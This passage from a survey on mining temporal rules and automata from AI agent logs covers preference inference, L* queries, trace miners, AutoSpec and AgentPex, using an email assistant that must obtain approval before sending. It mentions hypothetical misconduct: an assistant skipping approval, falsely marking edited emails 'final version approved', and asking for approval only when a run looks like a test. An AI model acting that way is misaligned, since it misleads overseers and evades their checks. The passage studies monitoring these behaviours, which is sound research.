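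Engler and colleagues assume that "Programmers are usually right". This is reasonable for Linux, where many people wrote the code and each provides somewhat independent evidence, but less so when people copy each other's mistakes. The researchers found the same missing unlock in five device drivers and the same misuse of freed memory in seven places, all from copying. In a commercial system, programmers kept checking whether a routine had failed, although it no longer could, because they had imitated code written for an earlier version. The tools still caught the copied errors in Linux, presumably because correct uses outnumbered them.

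The assumption is even weaker for a trained assistant. One policy produces all the traces, so even a thousand of them provide little independent evidence of what was intended. If training has taught the assistant to skip the second approval, it may skip it in nearly every run.

Engler and colleagues also look for contradictions, which don't depend on a majority. For example, code that finds a pointer (the address of some data) to be empty and then tries to read the data there must contain a mistake. Their tool found 79 such errors in one version of Linux, with 26 false alarms. Similarly, if the assistant adds "final version approved" to emails it edited after the last approval, something is wrong however often it happens. But the contradiction doesn't show whether the office wants a second approval or a more accurate note.

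### Rewards inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem. Suppose an office worker demonstrates the task and always corrects typos after approval without asking for approval again. The worker may see no value in a second approval, or may value it but forget to ask. A learner that assumes the worker acts almost optimally will conclude that a second approval isn't worth the time.

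Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner can infer without assuming that the person it observes is competent. They explain the person's policy π by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The learner has to find a pair for which p(R) = π. Every pair in the table predicts the worker's behaviour exactly.

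| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Plans well | Values a quick email without typos, and gives a second approval no value |
| Plans well but forgets about approval after small edits | Values approval of every new version |
| Ignores the reward and follows the worker's habits | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the worker does, 0 for anything else |
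| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the worker does, 0 for anything else |

Any reward function fits the observed policy π, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce π anyway. More observation doesn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the learner knows the whole policy. They also cite a result showing that whatever a helper does, however cautious, some reward function would make its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

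An obvious remedy is Occam's razor, a preference for the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and argue as follows:

- Given the simplest pair that fits, a program can calculate π by applying the planner to the reward.
- A few more instructions turn π into one of the last three pairs in the table. These absurd pairs are therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest pair.
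- Reversing both parts of any pair also preserves the behaviour. The new planner does with each reward what the old one did with its negative. This adds only a few instructions.

Simplicity therefore gives little reason to reject the absurd pairs, or to prefer a reward function to its opposite. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, because a contrived one could give any pair a very short name.

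Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that the pair most people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, because a full account of the planner would have to specify human biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the account would have to include how strongly. A critic can answer that any program that reproduces human behaviour must include this detail somehow. People's real goals and biases might be the shortest way to generate their behaviour, in which case the absurd pairs would be slightly longer. This objection is fair, but it doesn't rule out the opposite reward, which is still almost as simple.

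Another objection is that the argument proves too much, because by the same reasoning a physicist could replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* replies that physical theories with identical predictions are interchangeable, since we can use either one to make predictions. Preferences are different when an AI system acts on them, because a reward function and its opposite can predict the same behaviour from the worker, but a helper would do opposite things depending on which one it followed.

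People infer each other's wishes all the time and often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They hope that a few such assumptions and enough data will suffice. Learning from behaviour is still possible given their result, but some of the assumptions have to come from a source other than the behaviour.

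Methods for inferring rules from demonstrations make assumptions about what the demonstrator intended. For example, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues assume that the demonstrator satisfies the rule at least as often as random behaviour would. This prevents the learner from concluding that a careful worker is trying to break the rule and failing.

### What preference labels add

A judge can prefer something the assistant rarely does. Choosing "e a e a s" over "e a e s" is evidence that a second approval is intended, even if the assistant skips it in 99% of runs. The judge's choices depend on what the judge wants and notices, which the assistant's habits don't show.

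Asking a person to judge traces also introduces that person's mistakes. *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2023) describes how a program can detect some of these mistakes. If someone prefers trace A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one answer must be wrong. The same is true if they prefer a trace they have called unacceptable to one they have called acceptable. The program can then ignore the conflicting answers or ask the person to correct them.

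If a judge makes the same mistake every time, their answers won't conflict. For example, a judge who sees only the finished emails and always chooses the one without the typo will produce a consistent ranking that favours skipping the second approval. The judge's choices are also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applies to them too. Someone who keeps choosing short emails may want short emails, or may be too tired to read long ones.

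### What the trace leaves out

A rule can mention only what the vocabulary records. The letter a doesn't show whether the approver read the draft, so a run that the office would accept and one that it would reject can both be recorded as "e a s". More traces won't help, and neither will asking whether "e a s" is acceptable, because the correct answer is "it depends". From that answer, the designers can learn that they need to record another event, such as opening the draft. They could miss this if the learner accepted only yes or no.

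A trained model may also behave differently because of something the log doesn't include. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has influenced the results of behavioural alignment evaluations. If the assistant asks for approval only when a run looks like a test, a miner given only test runs will return the rule "no sending before approval". The designers could record which runs are tests, but the model might be responding to some other cue that nobody thought to record.

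### Asking with L*

If someone knows the information missing from the traces, the learner can ask for it. In Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, the learner infers an automaton from a teacher's answers to two kinds of question. It can ask whether a particular trace is acceptable (a membership query) or whether a proposed automaton is correct (an equivalence query). If the proposed automaton is incorrect, the teacher must give a counterexample, a trace that the automaton classifies wrongly.

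Xu, Wu and colleagues (2020) explain in *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* that L* keeps its answers in a table. Each row is a possible beginning of a trace, and each column is an ending. An entry is 1 if the beginning followed by the ending is acceptable, and 0 otherwise. L* treats beginnings with identical rows as the same state.

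For the assistant, L* first queries the empty trace, "e", "a" and "s". The office accepts all but "s", so the assistant may not send a draft that nobody edited, a case the original English rule left open. The row for "s" differs from the earlier rows, so L* makes it a second state and queries "s e", "s a" and "s s", all of which the office rejects. After these seven queries, its hypothesis is a two-state automaton that means "never send".

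The office rejects this proposal and gives the counterexample "e a s". L* adds "e", "e a" and "e a s" to its list of states, and filling in the traces one event longer takes eight more questions. "e" and "e a" now have the same row, since both are acceptable. But adding a sending to each gives "e s", which is bad, and "e a s", which is good, so they can't be the same state. L* therefore adds a column for the ending "s", which takes eleven more questions.

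| Beginnings | Acceptable now | Acceptable after adding s | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| the empty beginning; e; e e; e a e; e a s e | 1 | 0 | unapproved |
| a; e a; e a a; e a s; e a s a; e a s s | 1 | 1 | approved |
| s; e s; s e; s a; s s | 0 | 0 | violated |

This is the three-state automaton for the assistant's rule, and the office confirms it in a second equivalence query. The process takes 26 membership queries, two equivalence queries and one counterexample. The answer to one membership query, "e a s s", settles whether the assistant may send an approved draft twice, which could not be determined from the recorded traces.

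Equivalence queries are the difficult part. Someone who could check an automaton against every possible trace would need little help writing the rule. Shah and colleagues note that in practice developers usually test the automaton on sample traces instead. Xu and colleagues have a reinforcement-learning agent answer L*'s queries by trying sequences of events and observing the reward. No person has to answer them, but the automaton then describes the reward the environment gives, which may not be what the designers intended.

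### Questions that separate two formulas

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) removes equivalence queries. Its learner builds every LTL formula up to a size limit and keeps those that are consistent with the labels so far. It takes one as its hypothesis and compares it with another. If the two accept the same traces, it discards the other without asking the teacher. Otherwise it finds a trace that only one of them accepts and asks the teacher to label it. Either label eliminates at least one of the two formulas.

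Suppose the hypothesis is G(e → F a), "every edit is eventually followed by an approval", and the rival is the assistant's intended rule. The learner may show only runs that begin with an edit and include a sending. The shortest such trace on which the formulas disagree is "e s a", where approval comes after sending. If the office calls it unacceptable, that rules out both G(e → F a) and (F a) U s. G(X s → a) survives because it requires an approval directly before every sending, so the learner asks about "e a s s" to rule it out. The learner can ask about both traces even if the assistant never produces them.

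Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 formulas, 20 with unrestricted traces and 16 in simulated environments where only some traces are possible. The learner identified the correct rule in all 180 runs when it compared every rival. It needed an average of 16.2 labels with unrestricted traces and 12.5 in the environments. Ten of these labels were for an initial sample, so the targeted questions added only 6.2 and 2.5, even though the learner sometimes considered 5.1 million formulas.

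Random testing was much less effective. Another version of the method compared only three rivals at a time and sometimes stopped too early. It returned 135 wrong formulas in the environments, and testing each one on 60 random runs exposed only three of them. The formulas that 300 tests still missed disagreed with the correct rule in at most 0.2% of runs.

The teacher can also give hints in ordinary language. In one example, a robot must deliver each object before picking up another. The learner needed 16 labels when told that a delivery must follow every pickup, and 20 without the hint. Hints are risky if the learner uses them to exclude formulas. With wrong hints about the kind of requirement, the learner identified the correct rule in only 74 of 100 runs with unrestricted traces and 43 of 80 in the environments. The same hints did no such harm when the learner used them only to decide which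 rival formulas to compare first.

The learner identifies a rule only up to equivalence within the vocabulary. If e, a and s are the only events and happen one at a time, it could return

¬s ∧ G(X s → ¬e),

which means that the first event is not a sending and no sending comes directly after an edit. This accepts exactly the same traces as the assistant's rule. By Roy and Huang's measure it has size 7, and formulas of that size needed 20.9 labels on average with unrestricted traces. But if the office later adds an event for saving a draft, the short formula would allow the assistant to edit, save and send without approval.

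These experiments used a simulated teacher that always labelled traces correctly, and the learner knew the size of the target formula to within one. A real person might mislabel a trace, and one wrong label could permanently eliminate the intended rule. For example, someone in a hurry might notice the approval in "e s a" and accept the trace without checking the order. Roy and Huang leave human users and incorrect labels to future work.

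### Replacing some labels with comparisons

Shah and colleagues let the learner ask for comparisons as well as labels. They argue from earlier research that people compare examples more accurately than they classify them, although a comparison provides less information than a label. To connect the two kinds of answer, they assume that nobody prefers an unacceptable trace to an acceptable one. So if the office prefers trace A to trace B, the learner can discard every rule that accepts B but rejects A.

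For example, suppose the office prefers "e a", an approved draft that nobody sends, to the late approval "e s a". This preference eliminates (F a) U s, which accepts only "e s a" of the two, but not G(e → F a), which accepts both. Asking directly about "e s a" eliminates both formulas. A better comparison, between "e s a" and the abandoned draft "e", also eliminates both, because both formulas accept "e s a" and reject "e".

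The user sets a penalty for each of the two kinds of question, and the learner chooses between them by weighing these penalties against how many candidate rules each question is likely to eliminate. Shah and colleagues tested this method on the robot task described earlier, in which a wet robot must dry off before charging. L* needed 11 membership queries and two equivalence queries, not counting questions the robot could answer from a rule it already had. When the penalty for a membership query was four times that for a comparison, the new method needed fewer than 11 membership queries but more questions overall. As the penalty for membership queries rose further, each one avoided required an average of 2.03 extra comparisons. The new method still needed two equivalence queries.

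The answers came from a simulated teacher with randomly generated preferences, so the experiment doesn't measure how much effort the method would save a person. At two comparisons for each label, it would save effort only if people could make a comparison in less than half the time it takes to label a trace. The method might still be worthwhile if comparisons were slower but led to fewer mistakes.

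## What has rule mining achieved on language-model agents?

Every learner described so far takes traces in which each event already has a symbol. A language-model agent's log instead contains chat messages, reasoning, calls to tools (programs the agent can run, such as one that queries a database) and the text the tools return. Someone first has to reduce this log to a small set of symbols, because two runs of the same task almost never match word for word, and a miner that treated each line as a separate event would find hardly any regularities.

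### Turning logs into symbols

The simplest symbol for a step is the name of the tool the agent called. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) uses the tool's name when a message contains a call, and otherwise an action tag or a command. If the message has none of these, the symbol records only who wrote it and its content type. On twelve public datasets of agent runs, this produced vocabularies of 6 to 42 symbols. The researchers had to adapt the procedure to each dataset. For one coding agent, they grouped 175 commands into seven categories, such as "search", "edit" and "execute".

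Tool names alone would not be enough to write rules for the email assistant. Editing and sending are probably tool calls, but a person may well give approval in a chat message. "Yes, send it" and "Can you make it shorter?" would then both become "text from the user", so no rule could require an approval.

A language model can read the messages and sort them by meaning. Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, do this in three stages:

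1. The model reads the logs of many runs and proposes categories for the agent's actions and for the results of those actions.
2. It then receives the full list of categories and merges those that mean the same thing.
3. It goes through each run again and gives every step a pair of categories from the final list, one for the action and one for the result.

The program passes these shortened traces to Alergia. Like k-tails, Alergia merges the states of a prefix tree, but it compares how often each continuation occurs. It produces a Markov chain in which each state is labelled with a pair of categories. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues say that inventing the categories requires a powerful language model, but smaller models can assign them to new traces.

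With this approach, the assistant's log could have a symbol for approval, but the model has to determine which messages get it. "Looks good, but fix the date first" could be an approval or a request for an edit. If the model merges "approved" with "acknowledged" in the second stage, no later step can separate them. A developer can easily read the final list of categories, but has to compare the symbols with the original messages to find mistakes in the third stage.

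Some miners also keep details of the calls. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes a method that turns each observed path of tool calls into a rule with a precondition and an action. For example, if an agent recorded a knee symptom and then suggested an orthopaedic specialist, the method derives a general rule linking symptoms to specialists. Later runs can be checked against that rule.

### Automata from tool calls

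Cho and colleagues learn from whatever the agents did, including failed runs, without any examples of forbidden behaviour. Gold's theorem rules out identifying the true automaton from such data in general, so they record only which events directly follow which. They build a prefix tree and merge all states reached by the same event. A vocabulary of n symbols therefore always gives n + 1 states, including the start state.

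The table shows the result for the email assistant's three good traces, "e a s", "e e a s" and "e a e a s".

| Last event | What may come next (times observed) |
|---|---|
| none | edit (3) |
| edit | approval (4), edit (1) |
| approval | sending (3), edit (1) |
| sending | nothing |

These are the same four states that k-tails found with k = 2. The automaton rejects "e s" and "e a e s" because a send never directly follows an edit in the good traces. It accepts the abandoned draft "e a" because a run may end in any state. A last step deletes transitions that occurred only once, unless the state has no other outgoing transition. With only three traces, this would remove both transitions to a further edit and leave only "e a s", but most of the real datasets have hundreds or thousands of runs.

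Remembering only the last event seriously limits the automaton. Suppose the log also records saving the draft (v), and the good traces include "e a v s" and "e v a s". The automaton learns that a save may follow an edit and that a send may follow a save, so it accepts "e v s", which contains no approval. Alergia could in principle distinguish the two saves, because different events tend to follow them.

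The automata for the twelve datasets had between 7 and 43 states, and each took less than a second to build. Cho and colleagues measured replay fitness, the share of a trace's events that the automaton can follow, and reported at least 0.997 on unseen traces. An automaton that accepts everything would score 1, so they also tested whether theirs reject altered traces. On the datasets tested, the automata rejected at least 99.9% of real traces whose events had been shuffled. However, the automaton for a telecom customer-service agent rejected only 61% of traces with a single event deleted. An agent that skips a required step, which the assistant's approval rule is meant to catch, produces this sort of trace.

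They also compared their method with RPNI, a state-merging algorithm from 1992 that relies on negative traces to rule out merges that go too far. They had none, and on most datasets RPNI ran out of time after 120 seconds with much of the prefix tree still unmerged. On the runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, RPNI's model had 59,510 states, compared with 25 for the last-activity merge, and could follow only 65% of the events in new traces.

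RPNI produced so many states that most had too little data to predict the next event. Averaged over five datasets, its uncertainty about the next event was equivalent to choosing among 10.6 equally likely options. Predicting from each event's overall frequency gave 5.4, and the last-activity automaton gave 1.9. This is a clear case of overfitting, but it doesn't show how RPNI would do with labelled traces and more time.

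### Predicting which runs fail

Cho and colleagues next used the automata to predict whether an agent had failed at its task. They scored these predictions by AUROC (also called AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Their best score was 0.94, for the telecom agent, and their scores on the other eight labelled datasets ranged from 0.70 to 0.90.

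Replay fitness, which measures how well a run fits the automaton, predicted success or failure no better than guessing when used alone (AUROC about 0.50), so failed runs followed the mined rules about as well as successful ones. The predictions came from a separate classifier trained on runs labelled as successes or failures. It used measurements from each state of the automaton, such as the number of visits, the length of the agent's messages, the number of errors and how surprising the agent's next steps were.

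Dividing a run by state did help the classifier on SWE-agent, where the AUROC was 0.80 with these measurements and 0.72 with simple statistics about the whole trace. It made little difference on the telecom data. In a separate test, neural networks given only the sequence of events and similar statistics reached about 0.96, and adding the measurements from the automaton raised this to about 0.97.

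The researchers also built separate automata from successful and failed runs. For the customer-service agents, the two had the same structure, so agents failed while taking permitted actions in a permitted order. For SWE-agent, the successful runs used only 9 of the 25 states. The other 16 came from rare variations in how the log recorded the tools' output. If a miner given only the successful runs produced a rule that an agent should stay within the nine states, that rule would mostly describe the log.

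Another difficulty is that a monitor can score well at predicting failure because most runs fail. One simple monitor flags a SWE-agent run when the agent keeps returning to the same states, on average 32% of the way through. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.904, but 84% of the runs failed, so flagging every run would have scored 0.914.

### One automaton for four models

The customer-service data come from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle airline, retail and telecom requests. Cho and colleagues used runs from GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For each domain, they built one automaton from all four models' traces, and it replayed each model's traces with a fitness of 1.000.

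This is less surprising than it sounds, because the automaton was built from all four models' traces. A harder test is to build it from one model's traces and replay another's. Average fitness was still very high, at 0.962 for airline, 0.972 for retail and 0.990 for telecom.

Cho and colleagues conclude that the agents' environment shapes the structure of their behaviour more than the choice of model does. An agent often needs one tool's result before it can use the next. For instance, it has to look up a customer's reservations to find the number of the one to cancel. Any competent model will make these calls in the same order, whatever it is trying to achieve.

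This is useful because a developer who replaces the model may be able to keep the same monitor. It also makes the automaton weak evidence about any model's aims. As with the disabled send button described earlier, a model that asks for approval only because it has to looks the same as one that values human oversight. The automaton would not show what the first model might do once a developer removed the restriction.

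The models did differ in how often they took each transition. When the researchers trained a failure predictor on one model's runs and tested it on another's, the average AUROC fell from 0.877 to 0.786. So the frequencies depend partly on the model, but they can differ because of skill or habit as easily as because of aims. The evidence covers only four models, all more than a year old, on one benchmark.

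### Expert rules revised from labels

Labels give a miner information that an agent's habits do not. In *AUTOSPEC*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) start from expert-written safety rules for an agent and revise them using traces that people have labelled safe or unsafe. They expect such labels to accumulate in ordinary use, as people approve or reject an agent's actions.

The rules combine yes-or-no predicates about a single event, such as "this is a destructive command". AutoSpec has a library of 16 to 24 predicates for each kind of agent, and it classifies a trace as unsafe if any rule matches any event. It then repeats four steps:

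1. It runs the current rules on the labelled traces and collects the mistakes, which are safe traces it flagged and unsafe traces it missed.
2. It uses inductive logic programming (ILP), a method that learns logical rules from examples, to find the simplest combination of predicates that holds in every missed trace and in none of the wrongly flagged ones.
3. It uses those predicates to propose changes to the rules. It can add a condition, an exception or an alternative, or remove a condition.
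4. It tests each proposal on all the labelled traces and keeps the best one if it improves the score. Otherwise it stops.

Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a rule about deleting files. The expert's rule flags every destructive command. If people label some deletions of temporary files as safe, AutoSpec adds an exception for them. The new rule might still miss unsafe deletions made with `shutil.rmtree`, a Python function that deletes a folder and everything in it, so AutoSpec adds an alternative. The final rule flags an event if

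(destructive command ∧ ¬temporary file) ∨ uses `shutil.rmtree`.

A reader can see what each part of the rule does and notice that the exception applies only to the first part, so the rule would wrongly flag an agent that used `shutil.rmtree` on a temporary folder. A trace of that kind, labelled safe, could lead to another exception.

AutoSpec does not learn temporal rules, and Ma and colleagues leave temporal operators to future work. AutoSpec could learn the email assistant's rule only if somebody supplied a predicate that already depends on earlier events, such as "the current version has approval". It would need a similar predicate for one of the paper's own examples of danger, an agent that reads credentials and later contacts an outside server, because either action may be harmless by itself.

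### How well the revised rules work

The most informative test of AutoSpec used tasks it had not seen. Ma and colleagues had 191 traces from agents that run Python code and 100 from simulated household robots. They learned rules from 70% of each group and tested them on the rest. The F1 score was 0.957 for code and 0.842 for robots. The code rules raised no false alarms and caught 92% of the unsafe traces. The robot rules caught 89%, but a fifth of their alarms were false. The test sets contained only about 57 code traces and 30 robot traces, so changing a few verdicts would noticeably change these scores.

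The paper's headline scores are higher, at 0.98 and 0.93. Its main comparison puts them beside four alternatives:

- the expert's rules without any revision;
- a language model that classifies traces after seeing five safe and five unsafe examples;
- AutoSpec without ILP, which ranks predicates by simple counts;
- a random search through possible changes to the rules.

| Method | F1, code | False alarms / missed, code | F1, robots | False alarms / missed, robots |
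|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rules | 0.698 | 31 / 1 | 0.493 | 0 / 35 |
| Language-model classifier | 0.813 | 0 / 12 | 0.881 | 9 / 4 |
| AutoSpec without ILP | 0.480 | 0 / 26 | 0.667 | 0 / 26 |
| Random search | 0.692 | 32 / 1 | 0.493 | 0 / 35 |
| AutoSpec | 0.980 | 2 / 0 | 0.933 | 4 / 3 |

Ma and colleagues say these scores come from held-out traces, but this seems unlikely. Both of AutoSpec's scores equal the ones Ma and colleagues report elsewhere for the traces it learned from. The error counts for robots also cover all 52 unsafe traces in the dataset, which leaves none for learning. For code, the counts imply 38 unsafe traces for the other methods and 48 for AutoSpec, so the methods may not have been tested on the same traces. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how much better AutoSpec would do on new tasks.

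The code traces were probably also easier to classify than real ones. The unsafe traces came from an existing benchmark, while a language model generated the safe ones from prompts designed to avoid triggering the security predicates. The rules use these same predicates, so the prompts helped separate the two groups, although the expert's rule still raised 31 false alarms. The code traces averaged only 1.4 events, so there was little ordering for a rule to describe.

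The results show why fixed rules need maintenance. The expert's code rule flagged many safe traces, while the robot rule missed 35 of 52 unsafe ones. The same procedure improved both. ILP seems to matter a great deal, since the version without it missed 26 unsafe traces in each group. The language-model classifier is a reasonable baseline but not a demanding one, because it was given only ten examples.

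### What practitioners thought of the rules

Ma and colleagues also asked ten people to compare AutoSpec with the language-model classifier. All ten had more than a year's experience developing or deploying machine-learning systems. In each of four scenarios, participants saw a trace, its correct label and each method's explanation for its decision. They rated the methods from 1 to 5.

| Quality | AutoSpec | Language-model classifier |
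|---|---|---|
| Interpretability: how easy it is to see why the method decided as it did | 4.97 | 3.45 |
| Actionability: how easy it would be to modify the method to improve it | 4.83 | 2.73 |
| Trust: confidence in using it in production | 4.80 | 2.77 |

The largest gap was in actionability. Participants could propose exact changes to a rule, but they doubted that changing the classifier's prompt would fix one mistake without causing others. This supports a main argument for explicit rules, that people can correct them.

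But the participants already knew whether each trace was safe, so they did not have to work out whether a rule was wrong. Their ratings show they found the rules clear and were willing to trust them. People can also find a wrong rule clear, and trusting it would be a problem.

### Rules from the prompt

Developers usually give an agent written instructions, which show what they want more directly than the agent's behaviour does. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, which uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's system prompt (its standing instructions) and tool descriptions. It is allowed to extract only rules that these texts state explicitly. For an airline agent, it found 68 rules about the agent's messages and 36 about the order or combination of its actions. Other language-model calls then check each trace against the rules and give scores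 from 0 to 100.

Sharma and colleagues applied AgentPex to 424 traces from τ²-bench, produced by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. A run on this benchmark gets full marks if the agent's final message and the final state of the database are correct. Of the 58 Claude runs with full marks, 48 (83%) broke at least one procedural rule. Some violations were trivial, such as telling a customer that a changed itinerary "now makes more sense", which broke a rule against subjective comments. Others could matter more, such as the 11 cases in which Claude did arithmetic itself although the instructions required a calculator tool.

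The airline agent's instructions forbid it to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message. AgentPex found 449 violations of this rule in 140 Claude traces, 29 in GPT-4.1's and none in o4-mini's. A miner given only Claude's traces would find text and tool calls combined about three times per run, and would have no basis for inferring that the developers had forbidden it. AgentPex could detect the violations because it did not derive its rules from the agent's behaviour.

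The models also differed in ways that a shared automaton would obscure. Only o4-mini skipped a required identity check, which it did in seven cases. An automaton built from all the models' traces would accept a sequence of events without the check if that sequence occurred more than once.

AgentPex does not predict task failure especially well. The AUROC of its score for the agent's messages was 0.680, and a cut-off of 65 flagged 48% of the failed runs. This is partly because the score measures whether the agent followed its instructions, and an agent can follow them and still fail, or ignore them and succeed. Some wrong database entries also leave no sign in the conversation.

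Sharma and colleagues checked small samples by hand. None of 13 reported violations was a false alarm, and nine of ten extracted rules fully matched the prompt. These samples are too small to rule out a substantial error rate. Even if a fifth of all reported violations were false, there would be about a 5% chance of finding none among 13. The rules are written in ordinary language, so a language model has to interpret them, as it does with the principles extracted from preference data. The researchers did not measure whether repeating the check would change the scores. Checking a trace took an average of 139 seconds and cost about two cents, while replaying one through an automaton takes a fraction of a millisecond.

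A more basic limitation is that AgentPex can only find rules that somebody has written. If the email assistant's prompt says "get approval before sending", AgentPex will not add a rule that the assistant must get approval again after any edit.

### Comparisons with reward models

None of these results show whether mined rules work better or worse than a learned reward. A direct test would require mining rules and training a reward model from the same agent runs, then comparing the two on new runs. Literature searches found several papers close to this but no such study, although one may exist.

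In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) trained an agent with temporal rules as part of its reward. For each training task, a program carries out the correct procedure and derives rules from the trace. These rules specify which tools to call, how often, in what order and with what inputs. The agent's compliance score is the weighted share of the rules it satisfies. After training, a small model's accuracy on two kinds of task it had not practised rose from 8% to 46%, and its compliance score rose from 0.63 to 0.80. But compliance made up only half of the reward. The other half depended on whether the answer was correct and how closely the trace resembled the reference, so the rules may not explain all of the gain. The correct procedure was also built into the program from the start, so nobody had to infer what was intended.

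The same paper contains a real case of vacuous satisfaction. One rule, which Elkoussy and Perez used for evaluation rather than training, requires every name, file path and number in an answer to appear in a tool's output. They told three models to answer only from tool output or refuse. For the two larger models, more traces then satisfied the rule, mostly because the models refused more often and a refusal contains nothing to check.

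*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) also turns traces into a training reward. A language model extracts subgoals from the runs of strong "teacher" agents, and another agent earns a reward for the share of these subgoals it completes. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026) compares two kinds of reward from language-model judges. Agents trained with a detailed rubric completed tasks better than those trained with a generic score. For one small model, the task score rose from 3.25 to 3.87. This suggests that explicit criteria can help an agent learn, but the study compared the rubric with a judge's overall impression, not with a reward model fitted to human preferences.

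*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) learns a written rubric from labelled agent runs, and a judge then uses it to decide from the log alone whether a run succeeded. The rubric is "reward-free" because the judge doesn't need the environment's own check of the result, which can be slow, expensive or destructive to run in a live system. The paper treats passing a failed run as worse than failing a successful one, because it certifies a broken agent rather than just causing an unnecessary retry.

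Suitable data for a direct comparison already exist. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) provides pairs of complete tool-use runs, with the better run in each pair marked. Developers can use these pairs to train a reward model, and a rule miner could treat the better runs as positive traces and the worse ones as negative. Some of those labels would be wrong, though, because the better of two runs may still break a rule the developers care about.

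## Can people tell a right mined rule from a wrong one?

Somebody has to review a miner's output, because the traces do not show which regularities the designers want. Supporters of mined rules often call them "interpretable", but the word has at least three meanings:

- **Readable:** every symbol has a definite meaning, so a person can work out what the rule requires.
- **Rated as clear:** people report that they understand the rule.
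- **Usable for catching errors:** people can tell whether the rule is right or wrong.

Unlike a neural network's weights, a short temporal formula is readable. There is also some evidence that people rate rules as clear, including the practitioners' ratings of AutoSpec. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students gave good ratings to specifications written by a language model for real programs. These ratings don't show whether people would notice a wrong rule.

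Researchers have rarely tested this. Siu, Leahy and Mann (*STL*, 2023) looked for papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal-logic specifications interpretable. They found 25, and none had tested the claim on anyone but the paper's own authors.

### Reviewing Daikon's invariants

In 2002, Nimmer and Ernst asked 33 people, mostly graduate students, to verify small programs with the static checker ESC/Java. According to Staats and colleagues, Daikon's invariants made participants more likely to succeed on two of the three programs, and participants generally found it easy to remove the wrong invariants. But the checker helped them by showing which invariants it could not verify, and Nimmer and Ernst did not measure how many invariants people judged correctly.

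Staats and colleagues measured this without a checker. They gave 11 graduate students and 19 undergraduates one of three Java classes each, printed on paper. Participants first wrote five invariants of their own to get to know the code, then marked each of Daikon's invariants for the class as correct or incorrect. The table shows the average share of Daikon's invariants that they marked wrongly.

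| Java class | Correct invariants, graduates | Correct invariants, undergraduates | Incorrect invariants, graduates | Incorrect invariants, undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack | 9.1% | 25.5% | 44.5% | 58.6% |
| Matrix | 24.1% | 31.0% | 26.1% | 39.9% |
| Polynomial | 28.6% | 31.7% | 53.9% | 45.3% |

For every class, both groups did worse on incorrect invariants than on correct ones. The paper's introduction gives 39.8% as the highest share of correct invariants that participants misjudged, but its detailed results support the abstract's figure of 31.7%. The percentages seem to count unmarked invariants as mistakes, though most participants marked nearly every invariant.

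Daikon produced 85 invariants for the stack, 55 of them correct and 30 incorrect. A reviewer who rejected 10% of the correct ones and accepted 40% of the incorrect ones would keep about 61, of which 12, or a fifth, would be wrong. A reviewer with the undergraduates' average error rates would keep about 59, of which 30% would be wrong, compared with 35% before the review. That reviewer would also discard 14 correct invariants.

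Staats and colleagues could not find a simple explanation for the mistakes. Grades, programming experience and the length of an invariant all predicted them poorly. But some of the invariants that most people wrongly accepted fail only in unusual cases. For example, Daikon reported that the procedure for reading the top of the stack returns null exactly when the stack is empty. This is wrong because a program can put a null item on the stack. Daikon's test runs had not contradicted the rule, and most participants did not think of the exception. Review is therefore least reliable for the unusual cases that the tests also missed.

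Participants had only 24 to 42 seconds per invariant, depending on the group and the class. But they could assume that the program was correct, which made the task easier because they only had to compare each invariant with the code. Someone reviewing rules mined from the email assistant would also have to decide whether the assistant behaves as the office wants.

### Assertions written by a language model

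A larger experiment gave people more time, and they still missed many errors. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge ten assertions each, and participants spent over two minutes on each one. Each assertion was a condition on the result of a short function. Language models wrote the assertions, so they were not mined from traces, but they resemble the conditions Daikon reports on a procedure's result.

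The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the rate expected from guessing. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. More experienced programmers did no better.

The largest gap was for a function that returns the items two lists have in common, listing each item once. The incorrect assertion kept duplicates from the first list, so for the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, it required 1, 1 instead of 1. Only 10% of participants noticed the error, while 92% recognised the correct assertion. More reviewers would not help in such a case, because a majority of three participants judging independently would accept the incorrect assertion 97% of the time.

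Programmers also took longer to catch an error (123 seconds on average) than to wrongly accept an incorrect assertion (97 seconds). In a follow-up study, ten more programmers explained their reasoning aloud. They tended to do well when they could match each part of an assertion with part of the function's description. They relied on intuition in 12 of 50 judgements, and those 12 included 7 of their 11 mistakes.

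### Misreading temporal formulas

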